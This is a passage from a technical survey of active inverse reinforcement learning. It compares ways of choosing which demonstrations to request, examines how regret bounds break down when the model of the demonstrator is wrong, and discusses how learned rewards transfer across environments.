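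A measure based on regret is therefore not enough by itself. ActiveVaR scores a remote cell by what the apprentice would lose if it started there, even if it never will. Unweighted PAC-EIG likewise gives a mistake in a remote cell the same weight as one next to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the apprentice's discounted visits add up to at most 10. When it starts in one of two cells with equal probability, each of those cells receives at least 0.5 of a discounted visit and remote cells receive almost none. In the corridor task of Lindner and colleagues, the robot also started near one end, and questions about differences in return did much better than questions about the reward.

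### When the apprentice may start anywhere

In the 8 × 8 grid with uniform starts, Bajgar and colleagues found that Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG led to lower regret and lower reward entropy than earlier methods except ActiveVaR, which roughly matched them. But they ran each experiment on only 16 random grids, which is too few to separate methods that perform similarly. If one measure really beat another in three quarters of such grids, a sign test, which counts only how often each one wins, would detect this about 40% of the time with 16 grids. The results are therefore consistent with a tie or with a moderate advantage for any of the three.

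Policy entropy's poor result depends partly on which version Bajgar and colleagues tested. They computed the entropy from Boltzmann policies and did not test Cohn and colleagues' greedy version, which ignores how much better the best action is than the others.

Brown and colleagues gave each cell of an 8 × 8 grid 48 random features and made the reward a weighted sum of them. ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than policy entropy did when the expert gave single actions. When the expert critiqued trajectories, ActiveVaR was only slightly better than random questions. Brown and colleagues suggest that random questions were already informative because the features were dense. Each cell's reward depended on all 48 weights, so an answer about almost any cell gave some information about all of them.

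To check this, they built a grid with sparse features, a sparse reward and only a few informative starting cells. ActiveVaR's advantage over random questions was much larger there, but this result is an average of 10 runs on one selected grid. In a similar grid where every cell was a possible start, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

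This helps explain why the learner of Lopes and colleagues beat random questioning when the grid had a single hidden goal but not when every cell had an independent reward. Choosing questions carefully helps most when some states are much more informative than others. With dense features, every state gives a little information about the reward everywhere, and with independent rewards, every state gives some information about its own neighbourhood, so a random question is rarely a bad one in either case.

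### Ties and the expert's own randomness

The jail gridworld, an extreme case of unequal states, has a known goal worth 100 and three types of obstacle with unknown penalties. With Reward-EIG or PAC-EIG, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 questions in all 16 versions. With predictive action entropy, the learner asked only about the jail, where the expert's choice among five equivalent actions always has the highest possible entropy.

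Bajgar and colleagues designed the jail as a counterexample, but their ordinary grids contain ties too. An agent that moves into the edge of the grid stays where it is, so in every border cell at least one move has the same effect as staying put. This affects 28 of the 64 cells in an 8 × 8 grid. In a corner, three of the five actions are identical. If staying there is best, that tie is enough to rank the corner above a state where the learner doesn't know which of two actions is better. These ties probably contributed to the learner's stall after about 50 questions in the random grid.

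In the earlier workshop paper by Bajgar and colleagues, predictive action entropy did better than random questions at first in a random 7 × 7 grid and then levelled off. The two-action task shows why the measure can work early on. About a fifth of the entropy of the first answer comes from uncertainty about the reward, but after 100 demonstrations the share is below a hundredth, and the rest is the expert's own randomness. A designer who can ask only a few questions might therefore never notice the flaw.

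In the same 7 × 7 grid, asking about the state whose action values had the highest entropy never did better than asking random questions, although it had at first in the jail grid.

### How long the learner takes to choose

A learner that asks fewer questions may keep the expert waiting longer for each one. Cohn and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated driving task with 1,000 candidate rewards. The other cars' speeds were continuous, so there were infinitely many situations, and the learner could score only a random sample of them.

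Policy entropy found better questions than expected myopic gain when the learner had less than three seconds to choose one, because it was about 200 times faster to compute. With more time, expected myopic gain was better. Extra time did not improve the questions policy entropy found, probably because a longer search finds situations where the expert's action is even less certain but not ones where the answer matters more.

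The hybrid of the two methods, which used policy entropy to narrow down 16 candidates, matched or beat both at every time limit. Cohn and colleagues then let each learner ask a series of questions, with about two seconds to choose each one. That was enough time to score 400 candidates by policy entropy or two by expected gain. Policy entropy did better than expected gain, and the hybrid did better than both. The hybrid took only about 4% longer than scoring two random candidates by expected gain, because scoring all 16 by entropy took so little time. With four seconds per question, expected gain could score four candidates, and it then beat every other method, except the hybrid on the first two questions.

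In Brown and colleagues' critique experiment, ARC reduced the loss more per question than ActiveVaR, but its user would wait more than 14 minutes between critiques. ActiveVaR was almost five orders of magnitude faster, not the three stated in the paper's conclusion. It could show the user many more trajectories in the same time, so it would probably learn more per hour.

For measures that reuse the posterior samples, scoring questions takes negligible time compared with sampling. Bajgar and colleagues report about 5 seconds per question in the jail grid and about 5 minutes in the 10 × 10 grid on a single processor thread. Fifty questions in the larger grid therefore take more than four hours, whichever of their measures the learner uses.

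Neither Brown and colleagues nor Bajgar and colleagues tested expected myopic gain against their own methods. Bajgar and colleagues say that minimising expected regret directly takes too much computation, which is true for long trajectories or large tasks. But for single actions in a 10 × 10 grid, the learner could reweight its existing samples by the probability of each answer and solve 500 small MDPs, which would probably take much less than five minutes. The comparison would show how much worse the faster measures perform than calculating the gain directly.

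### What counts as one question

The result also depends on whether a question asks for one action or a whole trajectory. In their workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues chose both kinds of question by expected information gain about the reward. The learner learned more from one trajectory, which averaged 8.8 actions, than from one action. But it learned more from eight single actions, each in a state it chose, than from one trajectory, because an expert following a trajectory passes through many states where the learner can already choose the right action.

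Asking for trajectories therefore takes fewer questions but more actions from the expert than asking for single actions. Which is better depends on the task. A driver can easily drive for a minute in a simulator but would find it tedious to label dozens of unrelated frames. In the jail grid, the disadvantage of asking for only one action mostly disappeared, because a few states supplied nearly all the information and one action there was enough.

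### Beyond small simulated gridworlds

These gridworlds are unusually favourable to a Bayesian learner. The simulated expert acts according to the formula that the learner uses to interpret its actions, usually with the same β, and the true reward is drawn from the learner's prior. The learner also knows all the transition probabilities and can place the expert in any cell. Such tests can rank the measures when the learner's model is right, but they don't show whether the ranking would hold if the model were wrong, or with the cruder approximations of the posterior that larger tasks require.

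*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested Reward-EIG with three ways of computing the posterior in random 8 × 8 grids, where the learner could request up to 30 short trajectories. The paper's own Gaussian approximation did nearly as well as MCMC sampling. An earlier variational method, whose 90% intervals contained the true reward only about half the time, did much worse and stopped improving after about 10 questions. All three learners used the same acquisition function, so in this test a poor posterior was enough to remove most of the benefit of a good measure.

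The paper also tested active learning in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with eight state variables, six of them continuous. The learner started with one expert trajectory and then asked the expert for 10-action segments, choosing each starting point from 100 candidates. Over 10 runs, Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR both did substantially better than asking random questions. The candidates came from the expert's flights, so the learner could not ask about dangerous situations that a competent pilot never enters. A risk-based measure might have gained more from asking about those.

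In the table-setting task of Brown and colleagues, ActiveVaR led to smaller placement errors than random questions over 100 trials. They generated the demonstrations by computer and used the physical robot only to check the learned rewards. In a separate driving simulator, they gave the demonstrations themselves through a keyboard. As they gave more demonstrations, the learner's questions moved towards rarer situations, but they did not compare the learner's performance with that of another measure.

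More recent work also reports large reductions in the number of demonstrations needed, without comparing the three kinds of measure. Villin and colleagues' learner chooses the version of the environment where the expert will act. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations to learn an equally transferable reward than imitation learning, other IRL methods and an earlier method for designing environments.

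In several other comparisons, people choose between trajectories instead of demonstrating. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used neural networks as reward functions and found that information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. Information gain was the only one of the three whose questions beat random ones for every learning algorithm tested. The ranking agrees with the gridworld results, since entropy in this setting usually includes the annotator's noise. But the paper scored each learner by how well it predicted preferences, which is closer to learning the reward than to finding a good policy.

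Ellis and colleagues tested whether a learner should choose questions by the same standard the designer will use to judge the result. In one experiment, the learner inferred simulated users' views of good writing from comments on a pet health forum and was then tested on a philosophy forum. Scoring questions by predicted choices or by similarity of rankings worked better than scoring them by information gain about the reward parameters. With enough questions, though, scoring by predicted choices did best even when the result was judged by similarity of rankings. Ellis and colleagues suspect this is because the learner picks one question at a time. Matching the measure to the goal usually helped in their experiments, but it did not guarantee the best result.

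With real people, the measure must also produce questions they can answer. Volume removal, an older measure, selects questions whose answers rule out as much of the reward distribution as possible. If a robot shows two identical trajectories, each answer has a probability of one half under every reward, and the formula counts this as removing half the distribution. Bıyık and colleagues point out that volume removal therefore produces questions whose options users cannot tell apart, while information gain avoids such questions. Questions with more at stake are often easier to answer too. In a second driving test by Wilde and colleagues, simulated users answered correctly 96% of the time when the robot chose questions by regret and 92% when it chose them by entropy.

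*CRED* (2026) compared three ways of choosing questions with 25 human participants, who judged trajectories for a tabletop robot and a navigation task. The instructions told them what to value, so the researchers could compare the learned reward with a known one. In the tabletop task, the reward learned from CRED's questions had a median correlation of 0.97 with the known reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for the other two methods. The differences are large, but participants following instructions may answer more consistently than people expressing their own preferences. The correlation also depends on parts of the reward that may never affect what the robot does, so it could rank the methods differently than regret would.

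## Whether the bounds hold when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

A value at risk of 0.1 at α = 0.95 means that 95% of the posterior probability lies on rewards under which the policy loses at most 0.1. That posterior depends on a prior, a list of reward features and a Boltzmann model with a particular β. If any of these is wrong, the bound still holds for the posterior, but the posterior may not describe the demonstrator accurately.

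### What the 95% refers to

The 95% bound holds for 95 robots out of 100 only on average over the learner's prior, and only if demonstrators behave as the model assumes. Someone deploying robots would probably expect it to hold without these conditions. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) traces this mismatch to what each kind of interval treats as random. A Bayesian credible interval treats the data as fixed and the unknown quantity as random, whereas a frequentist confidence interval treats the unknown quantity as fixed and must contain it in 95% of repeated experiments, whatever its value.

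The literature sometimes blurs the difference between probability over sets of demonstrations and posterior probability. In the Bayesian REX work, Brown and colleagues define their goal as a bound that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for the demonstrator's true reward. The true reward is fixed, so the probability appears to range over sets of demonstrations. However, they compute a quantile of the posterior.

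The two readings agree in the limit of infinite data if the model is correct and the data identify the unknown quantity. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, notes that the readings no longer agree when the model is wrong.

### Tests that share the learner's assumptions

The evidence for the bounds comes mostly from simulation. In Brown and Niekum's main test, the 95% bound held in 98% of trials. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested the posterior itself on 100 random gridworlds, with similar results. With MCMC sampling, 90% intervals contained the true reward in 88.8% of states and the expert's action probability in 91.0% of cases.

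In those gridworlds the learner knew the expert's β and the distribution that generated the rewards. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) describes the general form of this check, in which the researcher draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from the model, and counts how often the intervals contain those parameters. The check can detect a bad approximation, such as the earlier variational method whose 90% intervals contained the expert's action probability only 73% of the time. But because the simulated people follow the model, the check can't show whether real people do.

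Good intervals for individual rewards don't guarantee a good estimate of what a policy will earn. In the same gridworlds, the policy with the highest average return under the MCMC samples averaged 112 under the posterior but scored only 75 under the true reward, where the optimal policy scores 100. A mismatch in the prior may explain part of the gap. The experimenters made the tenth of cells with the highest rewards terminal, so the agent could collect those rewards only once. The learner's prior left this out and allowed equally high rewards in cells where the agent could stay forever. Averaging scores whose scale differs between grids may also contribute to the gap.

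Brown and colleagues also tested Bayesian REX on human play. Its lower bounds correctly ranked four demonstrations of Beam Rider, including one by a player who moved and fired but tried not to hit anything. A correct ranking doesn't show that the bounds hold, because the order could be right even if every bound were far too high.

### Demonstrators who make random mistakes

Brown and Niekum also tested their bound on a demonstrator who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Over 200 gridworlds, the bound was highly accurate when the learner assumed a β above 1 and up to 10. At β = 50, the bound was often lower than the true regret. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations, so 50 was not an extreme setting.

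If the demonstrator picks one of the four moves uniformly at random 20% of the time and otherwise takes the optimal move, it takes the optimal move 85% of the time and each other move 5% of the time. The odds of the optimal move over any other are therefore 17 to 1. Where the optimal move is better by 0.3, a Boltzmann model with β = 10 predicts odds of 20 to 1. With β = 50 it predicts more than 3 million to 1, so to explain the mistakes the learner has to infer that the moves are almost equally good or that the mistaken move was the better one. Either inference can make its estimate of regret too small.

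No β fits this demonstrator exactly, because its random mistakes are as likely to be disastrous as trivial. A low β kept the bound accurate but made it looser.

Brown and Niekum removed duplicate state-action pairs because frequently repeated pairs dominated the likelihood. This may have made the demonstrator's mistakes more influential. If a demonstrator chooses correctly nine times in a state and wrongly once, the remaining data contain one example of each action, as if the two were equally good.

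Trinh and colleagues varied the share of suboptimal demonstrations in a small experiment with their stopping rule. Accuracy stayed above 95% until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The false positive rate, which measures how often the learner stops while its policy's regret is still too high, stayed below 5% until about 20% were. In their user study, 14% of the demonstrations were suboptimal in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task, where the participants had written the reward themselves.

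Those rates are within the range the method tolerated, which is encouraging only if people's mistakes resemble the simulated ones. The number of demonstrations the learner requested stayed within about 6% and showed no clear trend as noise increased, although a learner that detected an unreliable demonstrator should have requested more.

### One mistaken action

The two-action task shows how assuming a high β can make a learner confident in the wrong policy. The first action is better by 1 and the demonstrator's β is 1, so it picks the worse action 27% of the time. If it does so in the only demonstration, the apprentice copies the mistake, and the learner's conclusions depend on the β it assumes.

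| Assumed β | Posterior probability that the first action is better | Policy entropy, greedy policies (bits) | Value at risk, α = 0.95 | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.39 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.07 | 0 | 1 |

When the learner assumes the correct β, the value at risk exceeds the true regret. As the assumed β rises, policy entropy and value at risk fall together, so neither can be used to check the other. A learner that assumes β = 50 and stops when value at risk is at most 0.1 would stop after one demonstration. With this demonstrator, it would be wrong 27% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

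Active learning can make the error harder to correct. A learner that could query other choices would give this one a low score on all three kinds of measure and query the others instead.

### What more data can correct

With enough demonstrations, a learner that assumes the wrong β still finds the right action, because it can still infer the product of β and the difference in value between the actions. For example, if β and the difference are both 1, the demonstrator picks the first action 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 50 then infers a difference of 0.02, which has the right sign but the wrong size. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that a wrong β does not stop the learned reward from ranking policies correctly.

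This learner still gets the size of the regret wrong. Suppose it evaluates a policy that always takes the second action. After 100 demonstrations, the policy's value at risk would be about 0.03, while its true regret is 1. Normalised regret avoids this error because the scale cancels.

Fixing the norm of the reward weights doesn't necessarily prevent this error. In a never-ending task with two kinds of terrain, weights of 0.5 and −0.5 with β = 1 give every demonstration the same probability as weights of 0.51 and 0.49 with β = 50. The weights' absolute values add up to 1 in both cases, but raw regret is 50 times smaller in the second. Brown and Niekum's gridworlds also had terrain weights and no end, so this may be one reason their bounds were too low at β = 50. They attribute the failure to overfitting the noise.

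Assuming too low a β is usually safer than assuming too high a β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a test with four values of β, from nearly random to optimal experts, in which the learner assumed each value for each expert. With few demonstrations, the learner predicted the best action most confidently when it assumed a β below the true one. Across the whole experiment, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate, but the test did not measure regret bounds.

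More data doesn't help when the demonstrator's mistakes are systematic. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a theoretical result that the Boltzmann model yields the correct optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes optimal actions most often. If a person takes the worse of two routes 60% of the time out of habit, the learner will eventually infer with certainty that that route is better and calculate a regret of zero.

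*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a learner that sees the outcomes of an expert's choices. If the expert errs rarely, the posterior can still converge to the truth, but more slowly. Otherwise it converges to whichever wrong explanation best predicts the data. Systematic mistakes are plausible because people misjudge how good their options are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to know every action value exactly.

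Assuming a perfectly optimal demonstrator would be worse than assuming a Boltzmann-rational one. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of misspecification, while the optimal model is robust to none.

Errors in the discount factor are more serious than errors in β. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that even a tiny error in γ can lead to a badly wrong learned reward under any model unaffected by potential-based shaping, such as the Boltzmann model. This happens because shaping cancels only for the γ used to construct it. Suppose the learner's γ is too high by 0.01 and the potential Φ of some state is 100. Under the correct γ, the agent gets an extra reward of 1 each time it enters that state. Demonstrations don't limit the size of Φ, so only the prior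 keeps this error small. The paper proves a similar result for errors in the transition probabilities.

### A feature the learner doesn't know about

Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the demonstrator share the same reward features. In a simple example where the features differ, a person loses 1 unit of reward for every metre walked and 5 for passing a room where a baby is asleep, but the robot's reward model includes only distance. The short route saves 2 metres in every choice but passes the room in half of them.

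With β = 1, the person takes the short route 88% of the time when it avoids the room and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The robot can't distinguish these cases, so it sees the short route chosen 46% of the time and infers that walking is slightly enjoyable. It therefore always takes the long route. This loses 2 in the half of the choices where the short route avoids the room, for an average regret of 1.

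With a flat prior, the robot's value at risk per choice falls from about 0.38 after 40 demonstrations to 0.02 after 400 and zero after 4,000. The extra demonstrations make the robot more certain of a reward that doesn't fit the person. The same thing happened in the active inverse reward design experiment that left out interactions between features.

The robot could detect the problem by checking its predictions. It predicts the short route 46% of the time everywhere, whereas the real rates are 88% and 5%. But its overall rate is correct, so the error shows up only if someone thinks to compare choices near the room with the others.

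A demonstrator may also neglect a feature that is on the robot's list of features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) handles this with a separate β for each feature. The robot asks for extra demonstrations in which the person attends to the neglected features. When it interprets these demonstrations, it assigns a high β to those features and a low β to the rest. This method can't help with a feature missing from the list.

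### How the prior affects the bound

Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior and left the effect of other priors to future work. A vague prior can make the estimate of risk less cautious. Suppose the learner in the two-action task knows that β is 1, and we increase the prior standard deviation of each reward from 1 to 10. Before any demonstrations, this raises the value at risk from 2.33 to 23.3. After the one mistaken action, the value at risk is zero under the wider prior and 1.24 under the narrower one.

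The wide prior makes the learner more confident because it makes a large difference between the actions more likely, and a Boltzmann demonstrator rarely picks the worse action when the difference is large. Multiplying the prior's scale by ten has the same effect on the learner's confidence as multiplying β by ten.

After 100 demonstrations of the same choice, the prior hardly matters. For a policy that always takes the worse action, the two priors give bounds that differ by only about 2%. But in larger tasks, many states have no demonstrations. In the random gridworlds described earlier, the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. Even the truly optimal policy averaged −4 over the worst 10% of the posterior, on the scale where a random policy scores 0 under the true reward, because it didn't avoid cells where the posterior was still close to the prior. In such cells, a high quantile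 of regret mainly reflects the designer's assumptions.

### Estimating β

The most direct remedy is to measure how reliable the demonstrator is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does this in a calibration phase. The researchers give a person a known reward, ask for demonstrations or other feedback, and find the β that makes those responses most probable. In the two-action task with a known reward difference of 1, a person who picks the better action in 73 of 100 choices gives an estimate of ln(73/27), or about 1, with a standard error of 0.23. With only 10 choices, the standard error is about 0.7, so it would be hard to tell this demonstrator from one who chooses at random.

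Trinh and colleagues suggest adding a calibration stage to their method to estimate how careful the person is. The estimate holds for the real task only if the person is equally careful there, and that task may be harder or more familiar than the calibration task.

Estimating β together with an unknown reward is harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward. Brown and Niekum mention a method that learns β from many demonstrations of differing quality, but a robot with a handful of demonstrations from one person lacks such data. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still leaves joint inference to future work.

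A learner can still benefit from treating β as uncertain. Suppose it assigns equal probability to β = 1 and β = 50 before it sees the mistaken action. Afterwards it gives the first action a 14% chance of being better, and its value at risk is about 0.8. That is below the true regret of 1, but high enough that the learner would ask for more demonstrations.

### Giving the demonstrations less weight

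When statisticians doubt a model, they often temper the posterior, which means raising the likelihood to a power w below 1. With w = 0.1, ten demonstrations count as much as one normally would. Tempering widens the posterior but, unlike lowering β, doesn't change which reward fits the data best.

Tempering can therefore correct overconfidence but not bias. In the sleeping-baby example, setting w = 0.1 raises the value at risk after 400 demonstrations from 0.02 to 0.38, still well below the true regret of 1.

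Choosing w is also difficult. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) lists several methods, including SafeBayesian, which *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) describes as adapting w according to how well the model predicts. Five demonstrations provide little data for such a method. A model can also predict the demonstrator's actions well and still give an inaccurate bound on regret, as in the example of the habitual mistake.

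*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between observations instead. People compare two outputs of a language model, and the method gives less weight to comparisons that a cognitive bias has probably distorted. This depends on recognising which comparisons are unreliable. The paper suggests that the idea could extend to demonstrations.

*Supervised Reward Inference* drops the fixed model of the demonstrator and learns from data how behaviour relates to reward. The training data must pair behaviour with known rewards, and the behaviour must resemble that of the person the robot will learn from. Without such data or an assumed model, it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and how they act on it, according to a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the paper cites.

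For the randomness-seeking demonstrator, Villin and colleagues' bounds still hold when the demonstrator is not optimal under the assumed model or the assumed β is wrong, but with an added error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality. More demonstrations don't reduce this error, and the learner doesn't know how large it is.

A designer who can't estimate that error can at least recompute the bound under several plausible values of β and several priors. In the two-action task, changing β from 1 to 10 reduced the value at risk from 1.24 to zero on the same evidence. If the change is this large, the learner should keep requesting demonstrations, because its bound depends more on the assumed β than on what the demonstrator did.

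## Whether certainty about behaviour in one environment is enough

Even when the model of the demonstrator is correct, regret and policy disagreement describe behaviour under only one set of transition probabilities and starting states. If either changes, rewards that the learner did not need to distinguish may have different optimal actions.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where the left corridor is open and a locked door blocks the right one. The rewards for the two corridors have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The robot can only go left, so every plausible reward induces the same policy, and policy entropy, regret and value at risk are all zero. A learner that stops when its regret is at most 0.1 would stop before the first demonstration.

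When someone unlocks the door, the robot faces the earlier two-action task without any demonstrations, so its expected regret is 0.56 and its value at risk is 2.33.

The variance of each reward stayed at 1, so a learner that measured reward uncertainty would have detected that it was missing information. But it couldn't have obtained that information, because demonstrations at the locked junction reveal nothing about either corridor, and so the expected information gain about the reward is also zero there.

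Moving the starting point can have the same effect, because a learner using visit-weighted PAC-EIG makes almost no queries about states far from its original start. ActiveVaR guards against this by checking the regret from every starting state, but it still assumes that the door stays locked.

### Which differences never matter

Potential-based shaping is harmless under any transition probabilities if the reward may depend on the next state:

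r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along every path, however likely the path is. But the earlier formula, for rewards stored by state and action, uses the expected potential of the next state. That expectation depends on the transition probabilities, so this kind of shaping is harmless only in the original environment.

For example, a robot in a lobby can take the stairs to the east wing for a reward of 1, or the lift to the west wing for a reward of 0. Nothing else earns a reward, and γ is 0.9. Giving the west wing a potential of 10 raises the lift's reward to 9 and adds a penalty of 10 for leaving the west wing, which discounts to 9. The lift is still worth 0 overall, so the demonstrations can't distinguish this reward from the true one. If engineers reroute the lift to the east wing, the robot still expects 9 for taking the lift, but no later penalty. It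 therefore takes the lift and misses the reward of 1 for the stairs. If it had stored the 9 as a reward for arriving in the west wing, it would have taken the stairs.

Storing rewards by next state again makes it ambiguous how an action's expected reward divides among its outcomes. If the lift goes to each wing half the time and is worth 5 on average, the east wing could be worth 10 and the west wing 0, or the reverse. If the lift then changes to always go east, it is worth 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that no demonstrator model with this ambiguity can guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies when the transition probabilities change.

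*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) works out what remains ambiguous when the reward depends only on the state and the learner can observe the agent in every possible environment. Two rewards then lead to the same behaviour everywhere only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational, like the choice between dollars and cents. They call the rest experimental, because observing the agent in other environments can remove it.

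Even the scale of the reward can matter if the apprentice will receive extra rewards for particular tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives the example of a car that earns a known reward for parking and an unstated reward for driving the way its owner considers good. Doubling the unstated reward changes how much courtesy the car should give up for a parking space. In this setting, only adding a constant to the reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every task.

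### Accuracy for a particular target

A designer who knows where the apprentice will work can instead measure the apprentice's regret in that environment. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) studies how errors in a reward learned in one environment affect a policy in another. Its guarantees require that every reward that explains the expert's behaviour in the source environment also explains it in the target. The locked junction violates this condition because every reward explains the expert's behaviour while the door is locked.

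Metelli and colleagues consider the condition unavoidable when an optimal expert acts in a single environment, because the demonstrations don't show how much worse the other actions are. They suggest either observing the expert in several environments or assuming a noisy expert whose errors reveal this. A noisy expert doesn't solve the whole problem, because in the lift example a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses each action with the same probability under the true reward and the shaped one.

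The TRAVEL algorithm samples the parts of the source environment where errors could most affect value in the target environment. In one test, the source was a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle in the middle that bounced the agent back with probability 0.8. The target environments changed this probability to 0, 0.2 or 0.5. A policy that copied the expert's actions did worse the more the target differed from the source, while TRAVEL's reward led to an optimal policy.

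The condition seems to fail in this grid, so the success probably depended on how the algorithm chose among the possible rewards. A reward that also penalises the central cell would explain the expert's detour just as well, but the agent would then go around the obstacle even when the way through was clear.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) defines accuracy by the value lost in the same environment the learner explores. In its example, a person prefers treasure to a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is hard to reach. An error in the reward of a hard-to-reach state has little effect on value, so the paper's algorithm can tolerate it.

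That is sensible until the path changes. Suppose an attempt to reach the treasure succeeds 5% of the time and the carrot is certain. Recommending the carrot requires knowing only that the treasure is worth less than 20 carrots. If someone clears the path so that every attempt succeeds, the right choice depends on whether the treasure is worth more than one carrot, which the learner never had to find out.

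### Regret over a set of environments

If the apprentice may work in several places, the designer can list them and compute its regret in each. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such a list to decide where the expert should demonstrate next:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior.
2. For each environment T on the list, find the policy with the lowest expected regret, and record that regret.
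3. Ask for a demonstration in the environment where it is highest.
4. Update the posterior, using the action values of the environment in which the expert acted.

In symbols, the learner chooses the T that maximises

min over π of E[V*(r, T) − V^π(r, T)],

where the expectation is over rewards drawn from the posterior. With the locked and unlocked junctions both on the list, the scores are 0 and 0.56, so the learner asks for a demonstration with the door unlocked. If the highest score reaches zero, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward is optimal in every listed environment.

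Using the highest score is stricter than averaging. If the door is open in one building out of ten, average expected regret is 0.056, so a learner with a threshold of 0.1 would stop. Pooling the buildings hides the problem even more if the learner uses value at risk. The robot loses something only if the door is open and it picks the worse corridor. This has a probability of 0.05, so the pooled value at risk at α = 0.95 is zero, but it is 2.33 in the buildings with an open door. A designer should therefore compute the bound separately for each environment.

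This takes more planning, because the learner has to find an optimal policy for every sampled reward in every environment. With 500 rewards and 20 environments, that is 10,000 policies per check. The list of environments also has to be right, because a building left off it affects neither the average nor the maximum.

### Environments that expose the difference

Amin and Singh give an example of two explanations of an agent's behaviour that one environment can't separate. The agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square y is too, but less so. Blocking the way to x shows whether the agent will go to y instead. In another maze, the agent prefers y when it is 4 steps away and x is 11 steps away. With γ = 0.8 and no rewards elsewhere, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x.

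If the learner can set the transition probabilities however it likes, Amin and Singh show that it needs very few environments:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one. Each choice reveals which state has the higher reward. One environment tests all the pairs at once and halves the list of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst.
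2. In each remaining state, offer the agent a choice between staying forever and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds by binary search, for all states at once, until the agent is almost indifferent.

With 100 states, the learner needs seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven more to place every other reward within 1% of the range between the highest and lowest rewards. With 10,000 states, it would need about 35 environments in total. This assumes that the agent is optimal and that the learner sees the agent's action in every state.

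In a more realistic test, the learner could only add walls to a 10 × 10 grid. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The learner chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error in any cell averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. With a single maze, the lowest error was above 5.

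Earlier work cited by Villin and colleagues shows that two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently. A change to the reward cannot be detected from behaviour in either environment only if it is potential shaping under both sets of transition probabilities. In a grid of 100 squares with four moves, this condition gives 400 equations for 200 potentials, and usually the only change that satisfies them all is adding a constant. If the environments differ in only one transition, however, almost all of the original ambiguity remains. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses demonstrations from several environments to look for one reward under which all the experts lose as little value as possible.

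Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their method in a maze with three goals and patches of lava, where the learner could move the walls. In a fixed maze, the expert only walks to the nearest goal. The learner located all three goals and the lava by choosing three mazes in turn, with two demonstrations in each. Three random mazes weren't enough to find all the goals.

They also tested an approximate version on simulated robots. The learner saw 50 demonstrations across 5 environments, or 10 for the continuous maze. They then measured its performance in 10 new environments. In the table, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 is that of the expert.

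| Source of demonstrations | Continuous maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment, learning a reward | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| One environment, copying actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Learning from several environments usually helped, but choosing them by regret did better than choosing at random in only two of the four tasks. Certainty about behaviour in one environment was enough in the swimmer task, where copying actions from that environment worked better than any learned reward, probably because the same movements suit every version of the body.

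Villin and colleagues instead choose environments by how much information they give about the reward. They compared the methods on random MDPs with 20 states, giving the learner 10 environments to choose from and 100 demonstrations. When the environments differed from one another to varying degrees, their method without its warm-up period had a worst loss of 0.126 over 1,000 unseen environments. The worst loss was 0.165 with Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, 0.196 when the learner took the environments in turn, and 0.244 when it used only one. Copying actions from one environment led to a loss of 0.200, so a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy.

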